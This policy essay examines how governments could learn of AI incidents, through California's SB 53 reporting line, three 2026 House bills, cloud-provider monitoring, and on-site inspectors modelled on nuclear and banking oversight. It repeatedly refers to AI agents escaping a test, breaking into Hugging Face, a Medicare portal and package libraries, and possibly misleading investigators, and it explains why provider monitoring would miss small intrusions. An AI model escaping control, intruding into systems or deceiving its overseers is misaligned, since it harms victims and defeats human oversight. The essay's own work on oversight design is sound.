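The California Legislature's *Senate Bill No. 53* (2025) prescribes one form for developers and the public. It has four parts:

- the date of the incident
- the reasons it qualifies as a critical safety incident
- a "short and plain statement" describing it
- whether it was associated with a company's internal use of a frontier model

An outsider can provide the date and the description, but the other two parts are much harder. If nobody was hurt, an incident usually qualifies only if a model deceived its developer, which hardly anyone outside the company could know. The law doesn't penalise members of the public for getting this wrong, because its ban on misleading statements applies only to developers. It is therefore reasonable for someone who is unsure to write "don't know" and send the form anyway.

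The office "shall" review reports from developers and "may" review reports from the public. It doesn't have to acknowledge a report or tell the sender what happened to it.

The exemption from California's public-records law covers reports from the public as well as from developers. The legislature exempted them because they might contain information that could threaten public safety or compromise the response to an incident. Confidentiality should also reassure a researcher who doesn't want a powerful company to know her name. But it also prevents outsiders from checking whether the office ignored a good warning.

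The annual summaries will help only a little. From 1 January 2027, the office must send the legislature and the governor anonymised, aggregated information about the critical safety incidents it has reviewed. It can leave out public warnings that nobody opened or that it judged to fall below the threshold. The summaries would be more useful if they also gave the number of public reports received and read. California's register of agency reports, *Report Section 22757.13 of the Business and Professions Code*, lists no summary as filed so far.

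### Whether anyone uses it

When California's frontier AI law was new, the state's Office of Emergency Services (Cal OES) had not yet released its reporting system and offered contact details instead, according to Today's General Counsel's *How GCs Can Get Ahead of California's Transparency in Frontier Artificial Intelligence*. The Cal OES web page, *Transparency in Frontier Artificial Intelligence Act (TFAIA)*, now links to a secure portal where developers and members of the public can report confidentially. The page gives no figures on the portal's use.

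Legislators don't seem to know much more. Mission Local reported that at the hearing on 10 August, Rebecca Bauer-Kahan, who chairs the state Assembly's privacy committee, said it was "unclear to date if anyone is actually complying with SB 53". She also said that when the law passed, no frontier company had met its thresholds for an incident report. The portal may therefore have received very few incident reports from developers, if any.

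The office takes a narrow view of what people should report to it. A spokesperson told Mission Local that SB 53 "is not intended to make every cybersecurity incident involving an AI company reportable". That is a fair reading of the statute, but it would discourage anyone who had noticed an incident like the Hugging Face intrusion and was unsure whether to report it.

The Office of Emergency Services still has time to decide how it treats such reports. *Trust but Verify* (Ziosi and colleagues, 2026), a Carnegie Endowment guide to implementing SB 53, lists how to sort incident information as one of the early choices that will shape how California manages AI risks for years. One of its writers, Michael Chen, has since joined the office.

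### What a report in May might have done

If the RubyGems security team had filled in California's form on 12 May, the day it announced the attack on its code library, it could have described the attack well. But it had no injury to report and did not know whether a model had deceived anyone. The office would have been allowed to leave the form unread.

Hundreds of packages had "oai" in their names, which would have been a good reason to call OpenAI if somebody had read it. Outside researchers didn't publish the connection until 11 September, 122 days later.

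The line could have helped even more by combining reports. By 2 June a moderator was cleaning up the German wiki, where other agents were fetching the same sort of files as the RubyGems packages. If both victims had written to the same office, an official comparing their reports could have suspected a common source 17 days before an agent entered the Medicare portal and 39 days before the break-in at Hugging Face.

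That would have taken a lot of luck. Neither victim seems to have known that an AI company's agents were responsible, and few people would think to report strange edits on a German wiki to an emergency office in California. A line open to everyone is useful only to people who know it exists and suspect that AI is involved.

### Three bills in Congress

Members of the House of Representatives introduced three bills in the summer of 2026 that would bring reports to the federal government.

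| | FRONTIER Act | H.R. 9477 | H.R. 9333 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Who reports | Frontier developers must; members of the public may | Developers that the Commerce Department designates | Reporting is voluntary |
| To whom | A new Under Secretary of Commerce for AI Security | The Secretary of Commerce | A national database under NIST, the standards agency |
| Deadline | 72 hours for developers | 7 days, or less if serious harm is imminent or under way | None |
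| Introduced | 23 July | 25 June | 18 June |
| Effect on state law | Overrides state rules on transparency, outside audits and incident reporting | No express override, but limits on how states may use the reports | Probably none |

None of them had become law by mid-November, when California's governor, Gavin Newsom, was still accusing the federal government of failing to create any meaningful AI oversight. Any bill that hasn't passed when the current Congress ends on 3 January 2027 will lapse.

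**The FRONTIER Act** is the only one of the three that would clearly give the whole public a federal reporting line like California's. Jay Obernolte and Lori Trahan took the bill from the frontier-oversight part of their draft Great American AI Act and cut the reporting deadline from 15 days to 72 hours. A confidential mechanism would accept reports from developers and the public. The form would collect about as little information as California's, but the bill's definition of an incident is much wider. Loss of control, unauthorised access to model weights and deception of the developer would count even if they hurt nobody.

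The bill would displace the reporting duties in SB 53, New York's RAISE Act and a similar Illinois law. It might not close California's public line, because taking letters from the public is something a state agency does, not a rule companies must follow. The bill also leaves out the draft's whistleblower protections, so employees who used the federal line would gain no new protection.

**H.R. 9477**, the *AI Incident Reporting Act* (2026), a U.S. House bill from Representative Nathaniel Moran, includes no reporting line open to the public. Within 180 days of enactment, the Commerce Department would have to decide which models and developers could pose significant risks to national security or public safety. Those developers would have to report "reportable activity" within 7 days of knowing, or reasonably believing, that it had occurred.

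That activity includes certain dangerous capabilities and a model's attempts to evade oversight, get around safeguards or gain unauthorised access to systems. It also includes near misses that only luck or a third party kept from becoming serious. Behaviour that appears only because a test was designed to provoke it doesn't count if the model isn't in production use and the behaviour doesn't indicate how it would act in production.

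The Secretary of Commerce would have to tell ten congressional leaders and committee chairs about each report within 48 hours of receiving it if it shows an imminent or ongoing risk of serious harm, and within 30 days otherwise. In an ordinary case, Congress could hear as late as 37 days after the company first believed it had something to report. In urgent cases it would hear within nine days, and sooner if the department set a shorter deadline for the first report, as the bill requires for such cases.

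Both bills could have produced a warning before the Hugging Face break-in on 11 July. If the alert that OpenAI's staff traced on 27 June had counted as reportable and the deadlines had run from that day, the FRONTIER Act's report would have been due on 30 June and H.R. 9477's on 4 July. If the deadlines had instead run from the server takeover that OpenAI found on 5 July, the first report would have been due on 8 July and the second on 12 July, a day after the break-in. But OpenAI's on-call staff decided in June that the test could continue. A company that makes that judgement may well also decide that it has nothing to report, and it could cite H.R. 9477's exception for tests.

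**H.R. 9333**, the AI Flaw Reporting and Security Enhancement Act, would have NIST work with the cybersecurity agency CISA on common definitions, measures of severity and a national database of AI flaws, according to Quiver Quantitative's summary, *H.R. 9333*. "Flaw" here covers incidents, accidents and misuse as well as technical weaknesses. NIST could run the database itself or hand it to a university or research institution.

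The bill went to the House science committee the day it was introduced. It requires no one to report incidents and sets no penalties, and NIST would have three years to report to Congress on the work. A database like this could help officials see that several odd events are related, but it is much less suited to alerting them to an intrusion the day it happens.

### The case for a national hub

Policy groups were asking for a federal hub before these bills appeared. The Federation of American Scientists and Americans for Responsible Innovation have argued for one with voluntary reporting. CSET proposed a hybrid, in which organisations must report some incidents and may report others, and citizens can report too.

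The hybrid of mandatory, voluntary and citizen reporting seems the better design because each kind of report makes up for a weakness in another. A mandatory rule needs a definition, and some incidents will always fall outside it. Voluntary reports can include near misses and odd behavior that is only partly understood, but a company with something to hide won't send one. Citizens can report harms that the company hasn't noticed. There is also a case for making the hub national, since an agent that attacks a business in Ohio may belong to a company in California.

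The burden of reporting is a common objection, but for developers it looks weak, because a form that asks for a date and a paragraph takes little time to fill in. *When Reporting an AI Security Incident Is Not Mandatory* (Arnold and Llerena, 2026) suggests that the law could require a simple notice at once and the details afterwards where a full report would distract a company from containing an incident. The government's costs are a more serious problem. The FRONTIER Act would create a new office without appropriating any money for it.

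Companies also worry that a report will become evidence against them. H.R. 9477 would give them very generous protection. Nobody could use a report in a lawsuit or prosecution against the developer that sent it, and no federal, state or local government could use the information to regulate that developer or to penalise it for anything except breaking the reporting rules. Officials could still act on the report to prevent harm.

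The protection doesn't cover facts that officials obtain independently. A warning from a victim or researcher would therefore be unusually valuable, because a state could build a case on it but not on the company's own account. H.R. 9477 doesn't give victims or researchers anywhere to send such a warning.

People who report as members of the public get much less protection. SB 53 doesn't protect an outside tester if a company sues her over how she found the problem.

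A public line will also attract junk, including complaints about rude chatbots, reports from people who are unwell and perhaps false tips from a company's rivals. As a rough guide to the number of genuine cases, the AI Incident Database, which has catalogued AI failures since 2020, had about 1,600 incidents by July 2026, or roughly five a week. A small team could read that many, though a government line would receive far more messages than genuine incidents. Sorting them would take real work, but saying only that the office "may review" reports is a poor solution, because it lets the office avoid that work by reading none of them.

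### A right to report and a power to ask

An official who reads a public report will usually need to ask the developer questions, such as whether the agent was theirs, whether it is still running, and whether this has happened before. SB 53 lets the office receive the report and pass it on, but gives it no power to demand logs or question staff. Only the Attorney General can sue for penalties under the law, and only if a large developer has broken it.

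Even a report from the developer would answer few of officials' questions. Arnold and Llerena list what officials would want to know about the Hugging Face intrusion, including how hard the test environment was to escape, how long OpenAI took to notice and whether there had been earlier signs. None of these questions is on California's form. They also point out that the state laws are circular. The laws require a report only if an event involved deception or a higher risk of catastrophe, but officials often need more information to tell whether it did. Arnold and Llerena want agencies to have the power to make rules and investigate.

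The federal bills divide these powers strangely. The FRONTIER Act has a public line but no power to subpoena documents. It would let the Secretary of Commerce suspend a model on a written finding of imminent catastrophic risk, even though the department couldn't demand the evidence for that decision. H.R. 9477 would let the department subpoena records and testimony and fine a developer up to $2 million for each day of a violation. But the department could use these powers only to check whether developers had obeyed the reporting rules, and it would have no tips from a public line to help it decide where to look.

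In American aviation, one office collects confidential reports of near misses, and a separate agency, the National Transportation Safety Board, investigates crashes with subpoena power. In 2022 the government set up a similar board for cyber incidents, but without a statute or subpoena power. The Department of Homeland Security dissolved it by memo in January 2025, while it was still investigating a breach of telecom companies. An AI equivalent would be harder to dissolve if Congress wrote it into law.

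A public line can receive reports quickly even without the power to request information. A victim can fill in the form within minutes of noticing an intrusion. The problem is the receiver lag, because the law would allow a report from the public to wait indefinitely. Even OpenAI's Medicare email waited a day and a half in an inbox that staff checked daily.

The line is as independent of developers as the people who use it, but it will produce more false alarms than reporting by companies or employees does, and most people who use it won't know whose system they saw. A lack of reports is also very weak evidence that there have been no incidents while so few people know about the line.

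A public line is politically easy to defend, and California already has one. It is less clear whether the state will strengthen it. OpenAI, which had opposed SB 53, asked California to strengthen the law after the Hugging Face intrusion, according to Constantin's *OpenAI asks California to strengthen SB 53 after the hack* (2026). In November, Newsom released recommendations to expand incident reporting, require independent testing and let the state order an emergency shutdown (Governor of California, *Governor Newsom’s nation-leading AI safety framework is getting even stronger*, 2026). These are proposals, and the announcement doesn't mention the public line. Changing "may review" to "shall review within two days" would be a small change, and so would requiring developers to answer the office's written questions.

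## Cloud and compute providers as a source of warnings

Unlike most people who use a public reporting line, a compute provider at least knows which customer is using its machines, because it bills that customer. In January 2024 the US Commerce Department proposed requiring providers to report some of this information to the government. The proposal never took effect, and the reports would have missed the agent incidents of 2026 because they would have covered only foreign customers that train large models. But the proposal is detailed enough to show what officials could and couldn't learn from a cloud company.

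### What the Commerce Department proposed

The Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS), which runs the department's export controls, set out the proposal in *Taking Additional Steps To Address the National Emergency* (2024). It combined a system for identifying customers with a duty to report certain training runs.

Cloud companies would have had to collect every new customer's name, address, payment details, email address, phone number and internet addresses. They would also have had to verify the identity of foreign customers, including the people who own or control them, and keep the records for two years after an account closed or was last active. BIS explained that foreign hackers rent American servers, attack from them and move to new ones before investigators can identify them.

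The reporting duty applied when a provider had "knowledge" of a deal with a foreign person that could result in the training of a large AI model with capabilities useful for cyberattacks. BIS defined knowledge to include awareness that something was highly probable. Officials could also infer knowledge if a company had deliberately avoided the facts, so a provider could not have escaped the duty by declining to ask why a customer wanted 20,000 chips.

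The provider would have had to report within 15 days of the deal or of learning about it. If a foreign reseller had rented out the machines, it would have had 15 days to tell the American provider, which would have had to report to the department within 30 days of the deal. The report would have included the customer's identity, the expected start and end dates of the training run, and an estimate of the computing operations involved.

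The report also had to list any security breach in the previous four years that had given someone unauthorised access to a model's weights or source code. This was the closest the form came to asking about incidents, and a breach could have gone unreported for up to four years. Reports of "red flags", meaning patterns or activities that suggest malicious cyber activity, would have suited incidents much better, but BIS only asked the public whether providers should send them in too.

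The maximum civil penalty was the greater of $250,000 per violation, adjusted for inflation, and twice the value of the deal. A wilful violation could have brought a criminal fine of up to $1 million and, for an individual, up to 20 years in prison.

### Objections, and what became of the plan

Companies had raised most of their objections in 2021, when the department first asked for comments on customer identification. They expected the checks to be expensive, and some doubted that they would work, since a competent hacker can get around them. Others worried about European and Californian privacy law, or warned that the department's planned power to restrict certain foreign customers would push business to foreign clouds.

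BIS estimated that the rule would affect between 25 and 1,837 companies, depending on how many telecoms resellers also resell cloud services, and that running the checks would cost them between about $78,000 and $72 million a year in total. Both cost figures assume that each company opens at most 1,000 relevant accounts a year, which seems very low for the largest cloud providers.

The law firm Morrison Foerster pointed out in *BIS Proposes Rule to Address Challenges of Artificial Intelligence* that the definition of a reportable model was so broad it could have covered every sufficiently large model, and that BIS had left the technical threshold to later rules.

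The training reports lost their legal basis in January 2025, when President Trump revoked the executive order behind them. The identity checks rest on an older order, which a Federal Register (2026) notice still listed when it extended the underlying national emergency in March 2026. The government could therefore still finish the identity-check requirement, though the public record of BIS's proposal showed no final rule as of February 2026.

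In November 2026, BIS issued a rule that requires a licence to export advanced chips if the exporter knows that a data centre will use them to provide "significant" computing power to companies that are based, or whose ultimate parent is based, in China, Macau or another country under a US arms embargo. Since 2009, BIS had held that renting out computing power wasn't an export, according to Wiley's *BIS Issues Interim Final Rule on Remote Access to Supercomputing Capabilities* (2026).

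The threshold is 12 million units of "total processing performance", a measure that BIS uses to compare chips. An Nvidia H100, a widely used AI chip, scores about 15,800, so roughly 760 of them reach the threshold. Data centres that already serve such customers have 90 days from 19 November to get a licence, according to Morrison Foerster's *BIS Issues Interim Final Rule Targeting GPU Remote Access* (2026).

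Operators will now have to find out where their large customers and those customers' parent companies are based, which revives a small part of the 2024 plan. But BIS (2026) says the rule is meant to stop companies from evading export restrictions through data centres in third countries. The rule controls who may rent computing power and isn't designed to alert officials when something goes wrong.

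U.S. Congress' *Cloud Security Act* (2026), a bill introduced on 30 June, comes closer to a warning system. It would let cloud companies voluntarily tell the Commerce Department about suspected misuse by customers linked to US adversaries, according to Office of Congressman Josh Gottheimer's *Gottheimer, Moolenaar Introduce Bipartisan Bill to Close Loophole*. His co-sponsor, John Moolenaar, describes it differently, saying in House Select Committee on China's *Moolenaar, Gottheimer Lead Bipartisan Legislation to Close Loophole* (2026) that the bill "will require" providers to verify who their users are. The bill will lapse in January with the other pending bills unless Congress passes it first.

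Gottheimer's office notes that current law generally forbids cloud companies from giving customers' content or records to the government. The main barrier is the Stored Communications Act of 1986. It has an exception for emergencies involving a danger of death or serious injury, and another that lets a provider protect its own property. An agent copying a stranger's files might fall under neither exception.

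The same law lets a provider give anyone other than a government records about a customer, though not the contents of the customer's files. A cloud company that saw a customer's machines attacking a hospital could often tell the hospital, which could then tell the police.

### What a provider sees

*Governing Through the Cloud* (2024), by Lennart Heim and colleagues, makes the best-known case for using cloud companies in this way. It argues that compute providers can act as intermediaries between governments and AI developers, much as banks do in the fight against money laundering. Providers could secure the machines, keep records, verify what customers are doing and enforce rules by cutting off customers that break them.

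For warnings, verification matters most. The provider checks who the customer is, works out what kind of job is running and counts how much computing it has used. Heim and colleagues argue that providers can do much of this with information they already hold, without looking at a customer's data or code. Training a large model keeps thousands of chips busy for weeks, constantly exchanging data, while the load from a finished model answering users' questions tends to rise and fall with demand.

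A provider normally knows:

- who pays for the account, though often only through an email address and a payment method
- how many chips the customer rents, of what kind and for how long
- how much data moves between the machines and out to the internet
- what outsiders complain about, since the victim of an attack can look up which company owns the attacking internet address and write to its abuse desk

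A cloud company doesn't normally know what task a model is performing, what the model writes or what anyone intended. It can tell that a customer is running a model on 500 chips, but the load may look much the same whether the model is summarising contracts or searching for a way into a hospital's network. If a business uses the model through the developer's own service, the cloud company may not know that the business exists.

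Some of these clues have become less reliable since 2024. Toby Ord argued in *Inference Scaling Reshapes AI Governance* (2025) that developers can improve results by using more computing power to run a model, so a government can infer less about what a system can do from the size of its training run. Developers also train models by having them attempt many tasks and rewarding success. Much of this training consists of running the model, so it is harder to distinguish from ordinary use.

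### A training run and a weekend intrusion

No cloud provider could overlook a customer whose training run reaches 10^26 operations, the size at which California's SB 53 begins to apply to a developer. If the customer rents 20,000 chips and each sustains 4 × 10^14 operations a second, together they perform 8 × 10^18 operations a second. The run then takes 1.25 × 10^7 seconds, or about 145 days, and uses about 69 million chip-hours (a chip-hour is one chip working for one hour).

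Under the 2024 proposal, if training began the day the two companies signed the deal, officials would have received the report by day 15, with about 130 days of the run left. A developer could not have filed an incident report that early because there would have been no incident yet. However, the government would have known only that somebody was building a powerful model.

Even a run this large could have fallen outside the 2023 executive order's stopgap definition, which was to apply until the department wrote its own. The definition covered models trained with more than 10^26 operations on a single-site cluster with a theoretical peak of 10^20 operations a second. If the chips in this example sustain 40% of their peak speed, the cluster peaks at 2 × 10^19 operations a second, a fifth of the threshold. A slower cluster can train the same model if it runs for longer, so a threshold based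 on speed is a poor idea.

A customer could also divide the run among five providers, each of which would see only 4,000 chips. This is technically difficult because the sites must exchange large amounts of data. The November rule counts linked data centres together, which makes it harder for one operator to stay under the threshold by spreading a customer's work across several sites.

Now suppose that the same customer's agents break into another company and stay for 58 hours, about as long as OpenAI's agents were inside Hugging Face. If the models behind them occupy 16 chips, the intrusion uses 928 chip-hours, or 0.08% of the 1.16 million that the customer's 20,000 chips supply in that time. If the customer's use normally varies by 1%, or 200 chips, the intrusion is less than a tenth of that variation. The number 16 is a guess, but even 160 chips would be hard to notice.

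Network traffic isn't a much better source of warnings. The weights of a model with a trillion parameters, stored at two bytes each, take up 2 terabytes. A thief who copied them out steadily over 58 hours would need about 77 megabits a second, which many home broadband connections could handle. The provider would notice only if it knew which machines held the weights and that those machines rarely sent data out.

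The table applies this reasoning to several kinds of incident. The last column is a rough judgement, since there is no record of how often providers catch such incidents.

| Incident | What a provider might notice | Chance of a useful warning |
|---|---|---|
| A very large training run that nobody has declared | Thousands of chips busy for months | High, if the chips are rented |
| A model or a criminal renting machines with stolen payment details | Failed identity or payment checks | Moderate |
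| An agent attacking outsiders from a rented server | Complaints from victims and odd outgoing traffic | Moderate, but only once the attack has begun |
| Theft of model weights | Outgoing data from machines that are normally quiet | Low |
| Agents escaping a test but staying inside the developer's systems | Probably nothing | Very low |
| A chatbot giving harmful medical advice | Nothing | None |

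OpenAI's agents would have been hard to spot in its main providers' usage data. The Medicare intrusion involved commands to a website and some retrieved files, and the posts on the German wiki were just text. Much smaller companies may have been best placed to notice something. The agents that broke into Hugging Face prepared the attack from a machine outside OpenAI and used accounts on four other services. If it reads its abuse complaints, a company that rents out a single server for a few dollars a month could be more useful in such a case than one that rents out 20,000 chips.

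### What banks' suspicious activity reports suggest

American banks already report on their customers. A bank must file a suspicious activity report when it suspects a crime involving at least a set amount, which is $5,000 in most cases. The bank doesn't have to prove the crime, and the law protects it from lawsuits over the report. Cloud companies would want the same protection for their own reports.

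| | Bank's suspicious activity report | Cloud company's report under the 2024 proposal |
|---|---|---|
| Trigger | Suspicion of a crime | Knowledge that a foreign customer could train a model above the threshold |
| Deadline | 30 days, or 60 if the bank can't identify a suspect | 15 days, or 30 through a foreign reseller |
| Customer's knowledge | The bank must keep the report secret from the customer | The provider had to tell customers that it might disclose identifying information |
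| Volume | About 4.6 million in the 2023 financial year | Probably very low, since few customers train such models |

A 30-day deadline suits investigators who are tracing money, but an AI agent that broke in could be gone within two days. Banks are also supposed to phone the authorities at once about urgent matters, such as a continuing money-laundering scheme. Under a cloud version of the rule, providers would normally need to phone first and send the written report later.

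The banks' secrecy rule would be a mistake for most agent incidents. A bank keeps quiet because its customer is the suspect and might destroy evidence or move the money. When an agent has escaped its developer's control, the developer is usually the provider's customer and best able to stop the agent. The provider should call the developer first and an official immediately afterwards. Secrecy makes sense only if the customer seems to be hiding something, such as an undeclared training run.

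Over-reporting is the best-known weakness of the bank reporting system, which produces 4.6 million reports a year, or about 12,600 a day. A 2018 survey by the Bank Policy Institute, which lobbies for large American banks, found that law enforcement followed up on a median of about 4% of them. Most reports lead to no visible action, but the survey figure understates their value, because the institute had an interest in a low number and investigators also search old reports without contacting the bank.

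Előd Takáts explained in *A Theory of "Crying Wolf"* (2011) that if a government fines banks for missing a crime but not for reporting harmless transactions, banks protect themselves by reporting almost everything. The important reports then become harder to find, and raising the fines can make this worse.

That is a strong argument against attaching BIS's heavy penalties to a vague duty to report red flags. Cloud companies constantly receive complaints about spam and port scans (automated checks for ways into a computer), and a company afraid of the penalties could forward them all. The penalties would do much less harm in a rule about training runs, because whether a customer has rented 20,000 chips is a question of fact.

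### Providers with a stake in the developer

Cloud providers are often not neutral sources of warnings about the largest developers. Microsoft owns a large stake in OpenAI and rents computing power to it, and Amazon and Google both own stakes in Anthropic and rent computing power to it. If a provider's report led to an investigation, the provider could lose a customer and part of its investment.

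At an assumed price of $2 per chip-hour, the training run above would earn the provider about $139 million in revenue. California's maximum penalty for developers, $1 million, would barely matter by comparison. Under BIS's proposal, hiding the run could have cost the provider up to twice the value of the deal, or about $278 million. That would probably have been enough to make a provider that is also an investor report a large training run. It would have done less to make providers report incidents, because a company can sincerely believe that odd traffic means nothing.

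In one of BIS's examples, an American company buys a stake in a foreign AI developer and pays partly in credits for its own cloud. The company must report the deal if it has reason to believe that the developer will use the credits to train a reportable model. A rule for domestic developers could easily include the same requirement.

A provider that competes with its customer might have the opposite conflict of interest and be too quick to report that customer. Google, for example, develops its own models and rents chips to Anthropic, a competitor. Such a provider might also learn something commercially useful from the information it collected for the government, so the customer would have good reason to want a say in who at the provider could see the records.

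Some developers do much of their work without an outside provider. Google and Meta run large data centres, and xAI built one in Memphis. When a company trains a model on its own machines, a report from the provider is a self-report. If a company trains in someone else's data centre, the owner might notice the electricity bill, but in BIS's example of this arrangement, the company doing the training has the duty to report. Governments would need another source for these developers, such as telemetry that the developers agree to supply.

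### Privacy

Cloud customers include hospitals, law firms and newspapers, which have good reasons to object if the company that stores their files also monitors them for the government. Heim and colleagues reply that the provider can measure the size and type of a job without opening the files. This works well for large training runs. For example, a rule that applied only above 1,000 chips would exempt almost all ordinary customers.

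The 2024 proposal was less careful about identity data. BIS wanted providers to verify only foreign customers, but providers would have had to collect the same basic details from everyone to find out who was foreign. BIS said it had tried to keep the plan consistent with privacy law, and asked whether providers should delete the data of customers who turned out to be American. Deletion seems an obvious safeguard, because a rule aimed at foreign hackers would otherwise leave providers with identity records on nearly everyone who rents a server.

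Officials might also find other uses for the records. BIS wanted providers to keep them for two years so that law enforcement could access them if an account came under suspicion, and a future government might define suspicion more widely. Banking offers some support for this worry, since banks' reports of suspected crimes have become a database that investigators search for many purposes. A compute rule could limit such uses by stating which agencies may see a report and for what purpose.

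Large training runs need the least intrusive monitoring, but they have little to do with the incidents of 2026. To catch an agent that uses 16 chips, a provider would have to inspect the traffic or content of a great many innocent customers. That seems too great a loss of privacy for a source of warnings that would still miss most intrusions. Acting on victims' complaints is a better approach, because the provider then examines only the account that someone has complained about.

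### Speed, reliability and politics

For large training runs on rented chips, cloud and compute providers could be the fastest source of warnings, since they know about a job before it starts. For intrusions, the speed depends on when a victim complains and how soon the provider reads the complaint. If a victim wrote to the abuse desk on Saturday morning, an official could know by the afternoon if someone read the message promptly, but not until at least Monday if nobody checked messages over the weekend.

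A provider can usually identify the account responsible for an incident, which most victims can't do. That doesn't establish who caused the incident, because the account may belong to a reseller, a hacked customer or a business using another company's model. If providers reported nothing for a month, a government could reasonably infer that no unknown customer had begun an enormous training run on their machines, but it could infer almost nothing about agents.

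Warnings from cloud providers have a political advantage over the other channels because both parties want to keep China away from American chips. That concern led to the November rule and the Cloud Security Act. But rules written for that purpose will tend to focus on foreign customers, and the agents that entered the Medicare portal and Hugging Face belonged to an American company. Congress could widen the Cloud Security Act to let providers warn officials about any customer whose machines appear to be attacking someone. Cloud companies would probably accept permission to report more readily than a duty, and permission would also give them less reason to forward every complaint.

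## Officials and investigators stationed inside companies

A cloud provider can tell that a customer's chips are busy, but usually not what they are running. An official working inside the developer could ask the staff. The United States has stationed officials at nuclear power plants since the 1970s, so there is a long record of how much they notice and what happens when they raise a concern.

### Inspectors who work at the plant

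The Nuclear Regulatory Commission (NRC), the federal agency that oversees reactors, keeps at least two full-time resident inspectors at every nuclear plant. In December 2022 it had about 150 resident inspectors, including some at fuel factories and construction sites. They read operators' logbooks, watch tests and repairs, and check that the company has fixed the faults it has recorded. They also take safety allegations from employees. When something goes wrong, they make the agency's first assessment.

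The federal rule on access, which FindLaw reproduces, requires companies to give inspectors "immediate unfettered access", equivalent to that of regular employees, once they have shown identification and complied with the security and radiation controls. The plant must also give them a rent-free office where nobody can watch or overhear them. At reactors, staff may not tell their colleagues that an inspector has arrived.

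An inspector who finds a serious problem tells the plant's operators and NRC managers. The operators must correct the problem, and the managers decide whether to take enforcement action. The agency can order a reactor to shut down if the plant is breaking its licence conditions and poses an undue risk.

Before the resident inspector programme, inspectors travelled from regional offices and spent only about a quarter of their time on site, according to *Is It Working*, a review of the programme's early years. A trial began in 1974, and by 1978 the NRC had assigned 20 resident inspectors. In March 1979, a reactor at Three Mile Island in Pennsylvania partially melted down after a valve stuck open while the control room's instruments indicated that it was closed. By 1981, every operating site had resident inspectors, according to *NRC's First-line Nuclear Defenders* (Lochbaum, 2014).

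The accident also changed how the NRC receives warnings. The agency's *Backgrounder on the Three Mile Island Accident* lists among the changes a requirement that plants notify it immediately of significant events, and an operations centre staffed 24 hours a day. Without that centre, an inspector's warning on a Saturday could have waited as long as OpenAI's email to Services Australia did.

The number of accidents resident inspectors have prevented is hard to measure. An NRC staff member told CNN that inspectors had "found stuff the plants did not find", some of it significant, though NRC staff have an obvious interest in thinking so. Two well-documented failures are more useful for judging resident inspection.

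### The hole at Davis-Besse

In March 2002, workers at the Davis-Besse nuclear plant in Ohio found a pineapple-sized cavity in the steel lid of the reactor vessel. Leaking boric acid had eaten through more than six inches of steel. The cooling water was held in only by a stainless-steel lining less than a third of an inch thick, which wasn't designed for that purpose. The corrosion had gone undetected for at least four years, although the plant had two resident inspectors.

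The inspectors had seen many warning signs, according to *Nuclear Regulation* (2004), a report by GAO, Congress's audit office. Unexplained leakage of cooling water had risen from about 0.06 gallons a minute to between 0.15 and 0.25. Staff had cleaned boric acid off the air coolers 28 times in under three years, a job they had seldom needed to do before. A company official said that in 2000 he had shown one of the inspectors a report with photographs of rust-coloured deposits on the lid. The inspector didn't remember seeing it, but said the photographs wouldn't have worried him because he would have assumed the company would take care of the lid before restarting the reactor.

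Tests had shown that this kind of leak could corrode steel at around 4 inches a year, according to NRC's *Davis-Besse Reactor Vessel Head Degradation Lessons-Learned Task Force Report*. At that rate, acid would get through the lid in about 20 months. But only a few NRC staff knew of the results, and the inspectors' observations didn't reach a specialist who might have connected them with the tests.

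The agency's thresholds made this worse. The leak was well below the legal limit of 1 gallon a minute, so inspectors didn't pursue it, and from 2000 new rules kept minor issues out of their reports. An official at an AI company who passed on only events that met SB 53's definition of a critical safety incident would make the same mistake.

The NRC also hesitated to use its powers. After inspectors found dangerous cracks at similar plants, it wanted Davis-Besse to shut down and check for them by 31 December 2001. The owner wanted to wait until a refuelling stop in the spring. The NRC drafted a shutdown order, but then accepted 16 February, 47 days after its original deadline. GAO found that the agency had no specific guidance for such decisions and that its estimate of the risk was higher than it generally accepts. The lid held, and the NRC later estimated that it could have lasted another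 2 to 13 months.

### The warnings at Silicon Valley Bank

Supervisors at the Federal Reserve, the US central bank, had documented many of Silicon Valley Bank's problems before it collapsed on 10 March 2023. The collapse cost the federal deposit insurance fund an estimated $20 billion. Bank supervisors combine on-site examinations with monitoring from their own offices, so they are present less constantly than the NRC's inspectors, but they see confidential records and can order a bank to change.

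The bank had 31 unaddressed safety warnings when it failed, triple the average for its peers, according to the Federal Reserve (2023). GAO's *Bank Supervision* (2024) examined 16 of the concerns that supervisors had raised since 2018 and found that each one told the bank clearly what to fix. Three of the concerns open at the end of 2019 were about liquidity and risk management, both of which contributed to the failure.

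The supervisors didn't start an enforcement action until July 2022, and they hadn't finished it when the bank failed eight months later. The Federal Reserve's procedures listed ten factors for them to weigh, including the number of open warnings, but set no threshold for that number. Officials defended this approach because it let examiners fit their response to each bank. GAO wanted measurable criteria that would prompt action.

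The Federal Reserve's own review concluded that supervisors had underestimated the bank's vulnerabilities, so weak enforcement was only part of the failure. Still, the supervisors understood enough to write repeated warnings and then let months pass, whereas the inspectors at Davis-Besse saw the evidence and didn't understand it. Better access would have fixed neither problem. An official inside an AI company would need enough expertise to recognise a bad sign, and the government would need to have decided in advance what to do about one.

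The case for firm triggers is stronger for AI incidents than for banks. A bank's weaknesses usually build up over years, while the agents that broke into Hugging Face were inside for about 58 hours. A government that spent eight months on an informal enforcement action would still be working on it long after an incident like that had ended.

### Six days at OpenAI

The nearest AI equivalent so far is a private investigation. After the Hugging Face intrusion, OpenAI let in Hjalmar Wijk and Ajeya Cotra of METR, and Ryan Greenblatt, chief scientist of the AI safety organisation Redwood Research. *Brief independent investigation of agents' behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (Wijk, Cotra and Greenblatt, 2026) describes the investigators' terms unusually openly.

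The two sides reached an agreement on 29 July, 18 days after the break-in. The investigators had planned to spend two days at OpenAI, but the company invited them back twice, for a total of six days. They spoke in some depth with nine researchers and received about 1.2 million entries from the agents' message board, along with roughly 1,300 records of individual agents' actions and reasoning. They could ask for more data but couldn't look in OpenAI's systems themselves or question the main model involved, which OpenAI had locked away.

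The investigators took no payment. OpenAI gave them free use of its models to analyse the records, which would have cost about $400,000, or roughly $67,000 for each day on site. Many of the records were millions of words or word fragments long, so the investigators needed help from GPT-5.6 Sol, one of the two models whose agents had taken part in the attack. The investigators say that the model made errors they didn't catch for some time and that they can't rule out that it misled them.

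| | NRC resident inspector | Investigators at OpenAI |
|---|---|---|
| Works for | A federal regulator | METR and Redwood Research |
| Time on site | Full-time, for up to seven years | Six days, after the event |
| Access | Equivalent to an employee's | Data that OpenAI supplied, and interviews |
| Who decides what to examine | The NRC | OpenAI and the investigators, by agreement |
| Written findings | NRC inspection reports | A public report that OpenAI could redact |
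| Power behind them | The NRC can order a shutdown | None |

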